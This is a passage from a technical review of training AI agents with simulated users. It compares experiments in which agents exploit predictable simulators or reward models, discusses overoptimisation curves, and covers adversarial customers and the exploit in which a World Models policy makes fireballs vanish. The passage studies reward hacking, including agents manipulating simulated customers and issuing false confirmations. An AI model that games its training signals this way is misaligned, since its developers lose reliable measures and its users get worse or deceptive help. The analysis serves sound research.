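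The agent with the predictable customer learned faster and earned more reward in training. Its test scores also stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent's score on the retail tasks peaked around training steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The other agent earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 stayed level or rose, and eventually passed the first agent's.

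The fall in the agent's score with GPT-4.1 after step 700 is better evidence of hacking than the higher training reward, since a predictable customer may simply be easier to serve. If GPT-4.1 were just a more difficult customer, the agent would have scored lower with it throughout, but further training would not have made the agent worse. The curve has the shape of overoptimisation, and the restaurant policies of 2018 showed a milder version of the same pattern.

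However, the score that fell was measured with another simulator, GPT-4.1, rather than with people. GPT-4.1 may share some of DeepSeek-V3.2's habits, which would hide part of the damage, or have odd habits of its own, which would exaggerate it. The curves also don't show what the agent had learned. *LOGIGEN* suggests that it learned phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable answers from the customer, but it could have done worse with GPT-4.1 for a more ordinary reason, such as having got used to one style of reply.

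The experiment also affects how to read the paper's main result, in which the 32-billion-parameter agent completed 79.5% of tasks after the full training programme, up from 40.7% for the model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, and the overtrained agent's decline didn't show in that kind of test. The main agent had trained at the safer temperature of 1.0, so much of its gain may well be real, but a test with GPT-4.1 as the customer would have been more convincing.

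### One assistant and several simulated users

Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with people. They kept the starting model, the judges and the training method the same, and changed only the simulated user. The assistant was a 3-billion-parameter language model, and a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family simulated the user.

The basic role-playing simulator received a goal and instructions to act like a person, for instance by not giving too much detail. Suh and colleagues made the learned simulator by training the 14-billion-parameter model on messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each simulated conversation lasted at most five exchanges, as do 91% of the conversations in WildChat.

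They then recruited 283 people online. Each person chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side. At each turn, the person picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Everyone completed at least five turns.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
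|---|---|---|
| Role-play-trained against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Learned-simulator-trained against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Learned-simulator-trained against role-play-trained | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with a learned simulator measurably benefited people, but the same amount of effort with the role-playing simulator did not. Participants often described the assistant trained with the learned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found it too long or too literary. They liked the other assistant's thorough, tidy drafts but complained that its writing was stiff and full of bullet points.

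The choice of simulator probably mattered more in this study than it would in other kinds of task, because all the tasks involved writing. On a separate test made from real conversations, the assistant trained with the learned simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with the role-play simulator. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding, where tasks usually have a right answer, so how the assistant handles the user matters less.

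Both assistants in the study also replied to the same conversation history, which included the replies the person preferred. The weaker assistant could therefore benefit from the other's earlier replies. The gap between them might have been larger if each had held its own conversation.

### What the role-play-trained assistant had learned

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One was a second learned simulator, trained on WildChat conversations from a different period and with different chatbots. The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100, with a column for each way of training the assistant.

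| Simulator used in the test | No training | Basic role-play | Role-play with personas | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When tested with the basic role-play simulator, the assistant trained on it did nearly as well as the assistant trained with a learned simulator, but it fell about 10 points behind when tested with either learned simulator. Suh and colleagues suggest that the learned simulator may have given its assistant a wider range of conversations, or that the role-play-trained assistant may have got its high training score through behaviour that suited only its own simulator.

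The first row counts against the second explanation. If the role-play-trained assistant had found a trick that worked only on that simulator, it should have scored higher there than an assistant that had not trained with it. It scored 88.5 and the other assistant scored 88.7, a difference within the margin of error. With personas, the assistant trained with that simulator scored one point lower than the same comparison assistant.

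This differs from the Go and robot experiments, in which the adversary beat its victim far more often than a generally better player did. It is closer to Patwa's card game, where agents trained only against one fixed program did worse against that program than agents trained by self-play. The role-playing user was probably so easy to serve that the assistant learned little from it. A trick could still have made up for a lack of general skill and produced the tie, but the scores can be explained without one.

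Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the learned simulator with one trained on role-play that began from a real user's first message. In tests with a role-playing user, the gap in scores stayed about the same however long the conversation lasted. In tests with the learned simulator, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, but the role-play-trained assistant's score dropped more, so the gap grew. That assistant had not practised with users who withheld information or wrote ambiguous follow-up messages.

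The role-play-trained assistant improved from 60.9 to 72.9 when tested with the learned simulator, yet people saw no improvement. The judging may partly explain this gap. The two language models that scored the test had also supplied the reward in training, so an assistant could have learned features that those models score highly, such as tidy structure. That would raise its score with every simulated user but not necessarily with people. Shared judges can't explain why the learned simulator produced a better assistant, because both assistants had trained with them.

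Suh and colleagues recommend cross-partner evaluation as a cheaper substitute for tests with people. In their study it identified the right winner, but it would have been a poor guide to how much the role-play-trained assistant had improved.

### Real customers are harder to serve

A simulated customer can give misleading results even if the agent has never trained with it. *MIMESIS*, from researchers at Meta, reports the success rate of one fixed agent, based on GPT-5.5, on *τ-bench* tasks with different customers. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users. Its success rate was between 82.4% and 84.4% when three of the strongest commercial language models played the customer, and 47.6% and 48.7% with two much smaller models that had no special training.

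The gap of roughly 20 points between real users and the strongest models simulating them is not simulator hacking, because no policy was being trained. Those models tend to be cooperative and explicit because their developers trained them to be helpful assistants. This makes the agent look better than it is, but it doesn't necessarily make the models bad training partners. As with the simulated espresso shopper, the errors do harm in training only if they change which policy earns the most reward.

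The Meta team trained its own 9-billion-parameter simulator in three stages. It first trained the model to predict users' next messages on 21.2 million examples. It then trained the model on 2,155 conversations in which people had also written down why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on a mixture of simulation tasks. One task rewarded the model for acting out 13 awkward habits the team had found in those 2,155 conversations, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard, adding requirements late or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

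To compare simulators, *MIMESIS* groups tasks by difficulty and measures how far the agent's success rate with a simulator differs from its rate with real users in each group. With $w_b$ as the share of tasks in group $b$, the error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b\, \big|\, \text{success}_{\text{sim}}(b) - \text{success}_{\text{real}}(b) \,\big|.$$

The error was 0.188 when GPT-5.5 played the customer and 0.069 for Meta's simulator. It was 0.081 in a comparison between human participants, so on this measure Meta's simulator is about as close to people as people are to one another.

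Training gave the simulated customer a realistic success rate but did not make it sound like a person. On the same tasks, its communication style scored 51.75 out of 100 for similarity to people, below GPT-5.5's 55.20. On another test, a judge's accuracy at telling its conversations from human ones was still 38.7 points away from the 50% expected from guessing.

Real people can also be easier to work with than simulated users. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents with simulated users on eight kinds of task, including booking travel, guessing what the user is thinking of and uncovering the hidden twist in a story. They report that their agents could do better with real users than with simulated ones, because people naturally offered helpful guidance. Whether a simulator is harder or easier to work with than real people depends on the task. A person playing a guessing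 game may want the other player to succeed, whereas a shop's customer may be annoyed, in a hurry or asking for something the rules forbid.

### Training with a more realistic simulator

The Meta team then froze its simulator and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter agent. For comparison, they trained another copy of the agent with GPT-5.5 as the user. Both agents trained on five of the eight kinds of task from Qian and colleagues and were tested on all eight. In the tests, nine simulators that neither agent had trained with played the user. The table shows the average score across tasks for five of these simulators and the mean for all nine.

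| Simulator used in the test | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with Meta's simulator | Meta's simulator plus coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.85 | 31.10 | 32.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.33 | 30.88 | 31.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.75 | 27.21 | 29.78 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.59 | 29.76 | 32.08 |
| Sotopia-7B | 24.72 | 29.00 | 31.35 |
| Mean of all nine | 26.10 | 29.54 | 31.09 |

The agent trained with Meta's simulator did better in all nine tests, including the one with GPT-5.6, a close relative of the simulator that had trained the other agent. Suh and colleagues had similarly found that the assistant trained with the learned simulator did about as well as its rivals when tested with the simulators that had trained them.

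The last column adds a coaching method. Meta's simulator writes a private thought before each public message. A separate model reads the thought and the message, then writes a short note about how the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent sees this note and recalculates the probability of each word in the agent's original reply. Training then reinforces word $y_k$ with weight

$$g_k = \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi(y_k \mid \text{history, note}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid \text{history})\big]\Big),$$

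where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weight responds. A word that looks better in light of the note gets more weight. The finished agent works without notes.

Coaching improved the score in all nine tests, although by only 0.21 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also makes training depend more on the simulator, because the simulator generates the thoughts behind the notes, and those thoughts may not match what a real user wants.

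These results are good evidence that a more realistic simulator trains a better agent, but weak evidence about hacking. *MIMESIS* compares the agents using unfamiliar simulators and doesn't report how the agent trained with GPT-5.5 did with GPT-5.5 itself, so we can't tell whether it learned anything that worked only with that simulator. Training with GPT-5.5 also raised the agent's score with Ditto-8B as the user, from 19.53 to 27.59, so most of the gain came from training with any simulator at all.

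Training also lasted only 100 steps, which might be too short for this kind of damage to appear. The main training runs in *LOGIGEN* used batches of the same size, 64 tasks with eight attempts each, and its overtrained agent started to decline only after step 600.

The tests had no real users, and some of the nine simulators are poor substitutes for them. On a test of how well simulated conversations match real ones, Sotopia-7B scored 20.7 out of 100 and Meta's simulator scored 94.0. An agent that works well with nine simulators is probably more robust than one that works well with only one, but the results don't show how well it would work with real customers.

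### Personas, larger models and human data

Training the simulator on messages from real users is the only one of these repairs that the researchers tested by asking people to use the resulting assistant. Suh and colleagues also compared this repair with several cheaper ones on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that they had kept out of training. Each assistant writes the final reply in every conversation, and three language models not used in training check the reply against about 11 requirements. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more requirements than the other's.

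| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 51.1% |
| Basic role-play, 14 billion parameters | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message, 14 billion | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas, 14 billion | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Role-play with personas, newer 14-billion model | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Role-play with personas, newer 32-billion model | 63.3% | 59.2% |
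| Learned, 7 billion | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Learned, 14 billion | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Learned, 32 billion | 75.0% | 64.8% |

A persona is a short instruction, such as "be impatient", which the program picked at random for each conversation. Personas helped, and so did taking the first message from a real user. The assistants from these two versions were about even on WildBench, where the persona version had a win rate of 51.0%. The persona version scored about 2 points higher with both learned simulators, so it may have a small advantage in longer conversations.

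Using a stronger role-playing model to simulate users made little difference to the trained assistant. Suh and colleagues conclude that a stronger model writes more fluently but doesn't behave more like a real user. Their figures are consistent with a small benefit, since the assistant trained with the newer 32-billion-parameter model beat the one trained with the newer 14-billion-parameter model in 53.3% of comparisons (±2.7 points). But even the assistant trained with the smallest learned simulator did better against the untrained assistant than the one trained with the largest role-playing model.

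Qian and colleagues found that agents learned faster and scored higher when they trained with a stronger simulated user, GPT-4o, instead of the smaller Qwen3-32B. However, GPT-4o also served as the simulated user in the evaluation, so some of that advantage may have come from the agents' experience with it in training. Agents trained with Qwen3-32B still transferred well to GPT-4o.

Learned simulators improved with size. The largest one was better at predicting user messages it had not seen in training, and it produced an assistant that beat the one from the 14-billion-parameter version in 56.8% of comparisons. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model captures more of how real users write. WildBench favours these simulators somewhat, because its conversations come from the same collection as their training data. The study with people did not have this bias, but it tested only the basic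 role-playing simulator and the 14-billion-parameter learned one.

Raising the simulator's temperature is easier than these options, and in the *LOGIGEN* experiment it was enough to prevent the decline on retail tasks. But it only makes the simulator choose more evenly among replies it could already give, so a model that rarely refuses a reasonable-sounding offer will still rarely refuse one at a temperature of 1. *LOGIGEN* calls the change an initial step and recommends using several different models as simulators, along with personas and customers who interrupt.

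### Customers who don't cooperate

A developer could make overly agreeable simulated customers less so, which was the purpose of the 13 awkward habits in Meta's simulator. Without training on these habits, the simulator scored 73.9 out of 100 for matching human behaviour on *τ-bench*, compared with 80.2 for the full version. These scores measure only the simulator, and *MIMESIS* does not report whether an agent trained with the simpler version would have been worse.

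Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, went further and searched for the most difficult customer who is still reasonable. Their simulated customer has three parts. One keeps track of which goals the agent has met, another plans how the customer should behave next, and the third writes the message. The search changes only the planner's instructions. A language model rewrites them over four rounds, with 20 trial conversations per task, and keeps the versions with the highest score

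$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta\,(1 - C).$$

Here $S_j$ is 1 if the agent completed part $j$ of the task and 0 otherwise. $C$ is 1 if the conversation was valid and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for an invalid one. A conversation is valid if the customer provides all the information the agent needs and behaves naturally, consistently and in line with the original goal. Language models judge whether a conversation is valid.

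This setup has the same structure as the attacks on robots and KataGo, with the agent as the frozen victim and the customer as the adversary. The validity rule stops the customer from winning by making the task impossible. On *τ-bench*'s retail tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 58.8% of the time with a standard simulated customer and 38.4% with the difficult one. Its chance of succeeding four times in a row on the same task fell from 32% to 10%. The attack did not always work. On airline tasks, GPT-5.4-nano did about equally badly with both customers.

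Sharma and colleagues used these customers to test an agent, not to train one. Because the search looks for the worst case, the results don't predict an agent's success with typical customers. Training only with such customers could also teach an agent the wrong habits, just as the runner that retrained against its adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker.

Other developers have tried simulated users that think strategically, and *MIMESIS* mentions a group that has trained task agents with one. A simulated customer who bargains and questions the agent's claims should be harder to manipulate, which would make simulator hacking more difficult. This would help real users only if they resist the same things as the simulated customer. A customer who recognizes every sales trick would be as unrealistic as one who falls for them all. An agent trained with customers who bargain could also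 learn to haggle with people who just want a refund.

### Recalibrating the simulator

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, worked out how far a simulator's errors can distort an agent's score. Let $\delta_i$ be the average difference at turn $i$ between the probabilities of a real user's next messages and those of the simulator's. For a conversation of $H$ turns, with a reward of at most $R_{\max}$ per turn, they proved that

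$$\big|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H - i)\,\delta_i,$$

where $J$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. An early error has more weight because it sends the rest of the conversation in a different direction. If the error is the same size $\delta$ at every turn, the sum is $15\delta$ for five turns and $55\delta$ for ten, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit. This is only an upper limit, and the real gap may be much smaller.

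The size of $\delta_i$ also depends on the policy, because Wang and colleagues average it over the conversations the policy would have with real users. A simulator can therefore be accurate for the assistant a developer starts with but inaccurate for the one training produces. Training makes this more likely because it moves the assistant toward whatever earns reward, including behavior that exploits the simulator's errors. A developer who checks a simulator only once, against recordings of an older assistant, would miss this.

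Wang and colleagues tested the effect of calibration with a 4-billion-parameter agent on two tasks. In one, the agent helped a user revise a document and was scored with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a target text on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, it helped a simulated student solve mathematics problems. They compared two simulators. The first was an ordinary language model with instructions, and the second was the same model trained on example conversations and then frozen. The figures are averages of three runs.

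| Agent's training | Document editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Recorded conversations only | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the uncalibrated simulator made the agent worse at editing than it was before training. The agent's average output also grew from 2,470 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 4,000. The same kind of simulator helped in mathematics, so whether a flawed simulated user does harm depends on the task as well as the simulator.

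Wang and colleagues blame reward hacking. They observed that uncalibrated simulators accepted bad work and sometimes revealed the correct answer too early. Those early reveals could explain the editing result, because an agent that gets pieces of the target text from its simulated user can copy them and earn a high score without learning to edit, even if the grader makes no mistakes. However, they don't show that the agent learned to do this, and it might also have learned poor habits from a simulated user that never asks for corrections.

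They describe the calibrated simulator as matched to human behaviour, but a larger language model with access to the answers played the user in its training conversations. The experiment therefore shows only that imitating a better simulator can help. The evidence that human data helps comes mainly from Suh and colleagues.

Calibrating the simulator once may not be enough, because its error can grow as the agent changes. Wang and colleagues froze their simulator before training the agent. Suh and colleagues propose retraining the simulator repeatedly as the assistant changes, much as Carroll and colleagues suggested for their cooking game in 2019. They also propose starting short simulated exchanges from points in real conversations, so that the assistant has less time to drift into unrealistic situations. They tested neither idea. Repeated retraining would also require new conversations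 between people and each version of the assistant, and the main reason for using simulated users was to avoid the expense of collecting them.

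## How far the parallel between games and simulated users holds

The attacks on robots and Go programs may have the same cause as the failures of assistants trained with simulated users. The general claim is that a policy will exploit any fixed learned partner, so a simulated user acts as a reward model even if something else does the grading. The argument combines mathematical results with inferences from similar cases.

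### The argument in five steps

1. Once a partner's policy is fixed, its habits are part of the learner's environment.
2. In at least some situations, a learned partner behaves differently from the people it stands for.
3. The learner's score with the simulator therefore equals its score with people plus an error, and the size of the error depends on what the learner does.
4. Training raises this total, so it favours policies for which the error is large and positive.
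5. If training goes on long enough, the error keeps growing at the expense of the score with people.

Step 1 is Garrido-Merchán's exact result about games with fixed players. Step 2 is an observation supported by comparisons of simulated and real customers. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proves step 3 for an agent that trains in a learned model of its environment. Applying this result to a conversation means treating the user as the assistant's transition function, as Suh and colleagues do.

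Published work mostly presents step 4 as a warning. Yu and colleagues write that training "may exploit" regions where the model is wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri call such exploitation inevitable in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), and Lin and Tomlin expect it when training on simulated users in particular. Step 5 is an inference and the weakest part of the argument, because it fails for some kinds of error.

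### The error in the score

Suppose the same rule grades conversations with simulated and real users. Let $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns with each, and let $\Delta(\pi)$ be the difference:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + \Delta(\pi).$$

In the espresso example, this error grew from 2.6 to 7 points during training and hid the fall in the real score.

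The identity that Yu and colleagues use breaks the error down by turn. Let $T$ be the real users' transition function, $\hat T$ the simulator's, and $V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}(s)$ the reward that the policy would earn with real users from situation $s$ onwards. Then

$$\Delta(\pi) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t g(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(s,a)}\big[V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}\big[V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}(s')\big].$$

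The function $g$ measures how much better the assistant's position is after the simulated user's reply than it would be after a real user's reply. The average covers only situations that the policy reaches with the simulator, so a simulator's mistake that the policy never triggers has no effect on its score. A policy can raise its score by steering towards mistakes in its favour.

The standard limit on this error is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next state, and $\epsilon_R$ the largest error in the reward. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original limit, which in this notation is

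$$|\Delta(\pi)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

and prove a sharper one that nobody can improve without further assumptions:

$$|\Delta(\pi)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, no policy can earn more than 10. If the rewards are exact and the simulator misplaces 5% of the probability, the original limit is 4.5 and the sharper one is 3.1. At 20%, the original limit is 18, which is more than any policy can earn, and the sharper one is 6.4. Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy for the simulator falls short of the best policy for the real environment by at most twice the limit.

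A sufficiently accurate simulator therefore can't do much damage, however long training lasts. But $\epsilon$ covers every possible situation, including conversations that nobody has recorded. Developers usually fit a simulator to recordings, which keeps its average error on those recordings low. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial step that a policy learns to reach repeatedly.

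They also prove that the largest possible gap is limited by the reward of an imaginary agent that earns points for reaching situations where the model is wrong. This is again only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that an ordinary agent, which earns points for the task, will look for such situations.

Their experiments are more direct evidence. The researchers trained policies entirely inside learned simulators of four control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and then tested them in the original environment. With simulators built in the usual way, the policies failed at three of the tasks. When the researchers instead gathered data where the simulator was most wrong, the policies came close to the best possible score in all four. A simulator's errors in rarely recorded situations can thus ruin a policy, though a simulator of a pole is much simpler than one of a person.

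Dann and colleagues regard this problem and the exploitation of reward models as the same. When both the rewards and the environment are learned, their limit depends on a single combined error,

$$c(s,a) = \big|r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)\big| + \lambda\, D\big(T(s,a), \hat T(s,a)\big),$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one, $D$ a measure of how far apart the two transition functions are, and $\lambda$ a constant. A wrong reply counts in the same way as a wrong grade. This is the most exact sense in which a simulated user acts as a reward model.

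### What happens with reward models

Researchers have measured overoptimisation much more carefully for reward models than for simulated users. Human ratings are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

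They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers. Let $d$ be the square root of this divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score rises until $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. They found a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They had chosen that formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

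Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger language model did not overoptimise more, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the curve may not hold for more capable models.

Selecting for errors is not enough to make the true score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both with normal distributions. Each extra point of proxy score then brings on average

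$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true score. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real and the true score never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to something else: optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy learned from, and there its scores become less reliable.

The same decline appeared in more recent experiments in other settings. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained on medical questions with a scoring checklist. Its true score reached 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its checklist score kept rising to 72%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

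The true score doesn't always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. In other cases the true score doesn't fall at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every true score by the same amount. Nothing can exploit this error, because the proxy still ranks all answers correctly.

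Step 5 is therefore not always true. It holds only if the simulator's errors change the ranking of policies that training can reach. They often do in practice, but a developer has to check this for each simulator and task. Even a much stronger result depends on conditions of this kind. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, flawed objective tends to cause a catastrophe. They also find that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces good results.

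How much optimisation is safe depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation can't help much and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the gain that the data can support means going from, say, 100 comparisons to 100 million. Their formula fitted experiments with three sizes of reward model closely. No such formula exists in their work for simulated users, whose training data are conversations, but a simulator built from few conversations probably has a similar limit.

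Collecting new data during training helps, but perhaps not for long. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updating a proxy that predicted only an expert's scores restored its agreement with the expert, but each time the policy overoptimised it again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more resistant to overoptimisation. These results are a reason for caution about the plan to retrain a simulated user periodically.

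### A learned video game

A policy can also exploit a simulator that only supplies the environment, as an experiment with the video game *Doom* showed. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They trained a neural network on the recordings to predict what would happen next and whether the player would die. They then trained a small policy entirely inside this imitation of the game. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

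In early runs, the policy found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the policy could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy had an unusual advantage because it could see the internal state of the network simulating the game, whereas an assistant normally sees only the simulated user's messages.

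Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the temperature at which the network chose what happened next. The table gives average scores and standard deviations.

| Temperature in training | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
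| Random play | n/a | 210 ± 108 |

The policies with the highest training scores did no better than random play in the real game. The policy that did best in the real game had trained at a temperature of 1.15, where the learned game was harder than the real one. *LOGIGEN* later reported a similar benefit from making a simulated customer less predictable.

At a temperature of 0.10, the imaginary monsters never fired, whatever the policy did. Almost any policy would have survived, so this one got no practice and had nothing to learn. Its result therefore isn't really an exploit, unlike that of the early policy that made fireballs vanish. The score of random play inside the learned game would help to separate the two cases, but the table doesn't include it.

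### How assistance differs from an attack

In an attack, the frozen partner is the real target, so $J_{\text{sim}}$ and $J_{\text{real}}$ are the same for the attacker and $\Delta$ is zero. The adversary only has to beat KataGo, whereas an assistant that satisfies only its simulator has failed. The attacks are therefore good evidence that training can find rare mistakes in a strong partner, which supports step 4. They are much weaker evidence for step 5, because the adversaries started with no general skill to lose.

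Robot sports and Go are also zero-sum, so every mistake by the victim helps the adversary. A customer's and an assistant's goals mostly align. Booking the right flight satisfies simulated and real customers alike, and training favors an exploit only if it gets more reward than honest help. The paper on natural language feedback argues that, under simplifying assumptions, training on a proxy score raises the true score as long as the two scores are positively correlated across the model's current answers. That correlation can disappear as the answers change.

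A cooperative simulated user can also limit what an AI system learns, even when the system finds no exploit. Lin and Tomlin describe a simulated student who understands every explanation immediately, so a tutor trained with this student doesn't need to learn to explain things well. A simulated patient who volunteers every symptom likewise gives a medical assistant no practice in asking questions. In competitive tasks such as sales, the two sides' interests diverge again, and exploits become more likely.

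#### Starting from a trained model

The first adversaries in Go and the robot sports started from random weights, while an assistant starts as a fluent language model. Developers can keep the assistant close to that starting model by subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the two, which should rule out the strangest exploits. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true ("gold") score as stopping training early, with no improvement in that score at a given distance from the starting model.

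A small divergence is not necessarily safe either. The legal model's accuracy had already fallen to 33% at a divergence of about 0.007, and Gao and colleagues note that a tiny, carefully chosen change can alter behaviour substantially.

Staying near the starting model also helps only if the simulator is accurate there. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma in which the error comes from the simulator's error on its recordings and from the distance between the new policy and the one that produced those recordings. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned from conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, but their assistant started as a much smaller model from another family. A penalty for moving away from that smaller model would not have kept the assistant close to the GPT models in the recordings.

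*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports that ordinary simulators become distorted and less varied when the assistant's policy changes. Telling the simulator what kind of assistant it was talking to corrected this in the paper's tests.

Yu and colleagues suggest penalising the simulator's likely error instead of distance. They train the policy on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

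where $u$ is an estimate of how wrong the model is in each situation. If $u$ is never too low, the score in training can't exceed the true score, which removes the reward for exploiting errors. For a simulated user, $u$ might come from the disagreement between several simulators, but it would be too low wherever they all make the same mistake.

#### Checking the result

An exact checker, such as a program that inspects a shop's database, makes $\epsilon_R$ zero in the simulation lemma, but the term for wrong replies remains. How much a checker helps therefore depends on what the simulated user can reveal. The user has little influence on the result when the task is to write code that passes a test, which fits Suh and colleagues' results in coding. But if the user knows the answer that the checker tests for, a careless reply can reveal it.

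The checkers that grade tasks also contain mistakes. According to the essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, OpenAI audited part of a popular programming test and found that the checkers for 18.8% of the audited tasks tested for features the instructions had not mentioned.

#### Weaknesses of real people

Some exploits work on real people too. If a false booking confirmation pleases real and simulated customers equally, $J_{\text{sim}}$ and $J_{\text{real}}$ are both high and $\Delta$ is zero. The harm arises because what people reward differs from what is good for them, and a more realistic simulator would reproduce that difference. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second source of overoptimisation and give the example of a robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their experiments treated the gold model's score as the truth by definition, so they did not cover this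 source.

*MIMESIS* states that its scores do not measure users' trust, autonomy or long-term welfare. A test with real people can reveal simulator hacking, but it can miss manipulation if those people only rate the conversation at the end.

### Three reasons for a failed transfer

An assistant may do worse with a new partner for at least three reasons. The partner's unfamiliar style may throw off an otherwise capable assistant. The assistant's skill may be narrow because its training partner required too little of it. Or the assistant may have earned part of its training score by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. A cross-partner evaluation can show a drop in all three cases.

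The controls from the robot experiments and the cycle in Go suggest ways to separate them:

| Test | If the partner is unfamiliar | If the skill is narrow | If there is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the training simulator's messages without changing its decisions | Score falls | Little change | Little change |
| Compare the assistant with a more broadly skilled one on the training simulator | No clear prediction | Level or behind | Clearly ahead |
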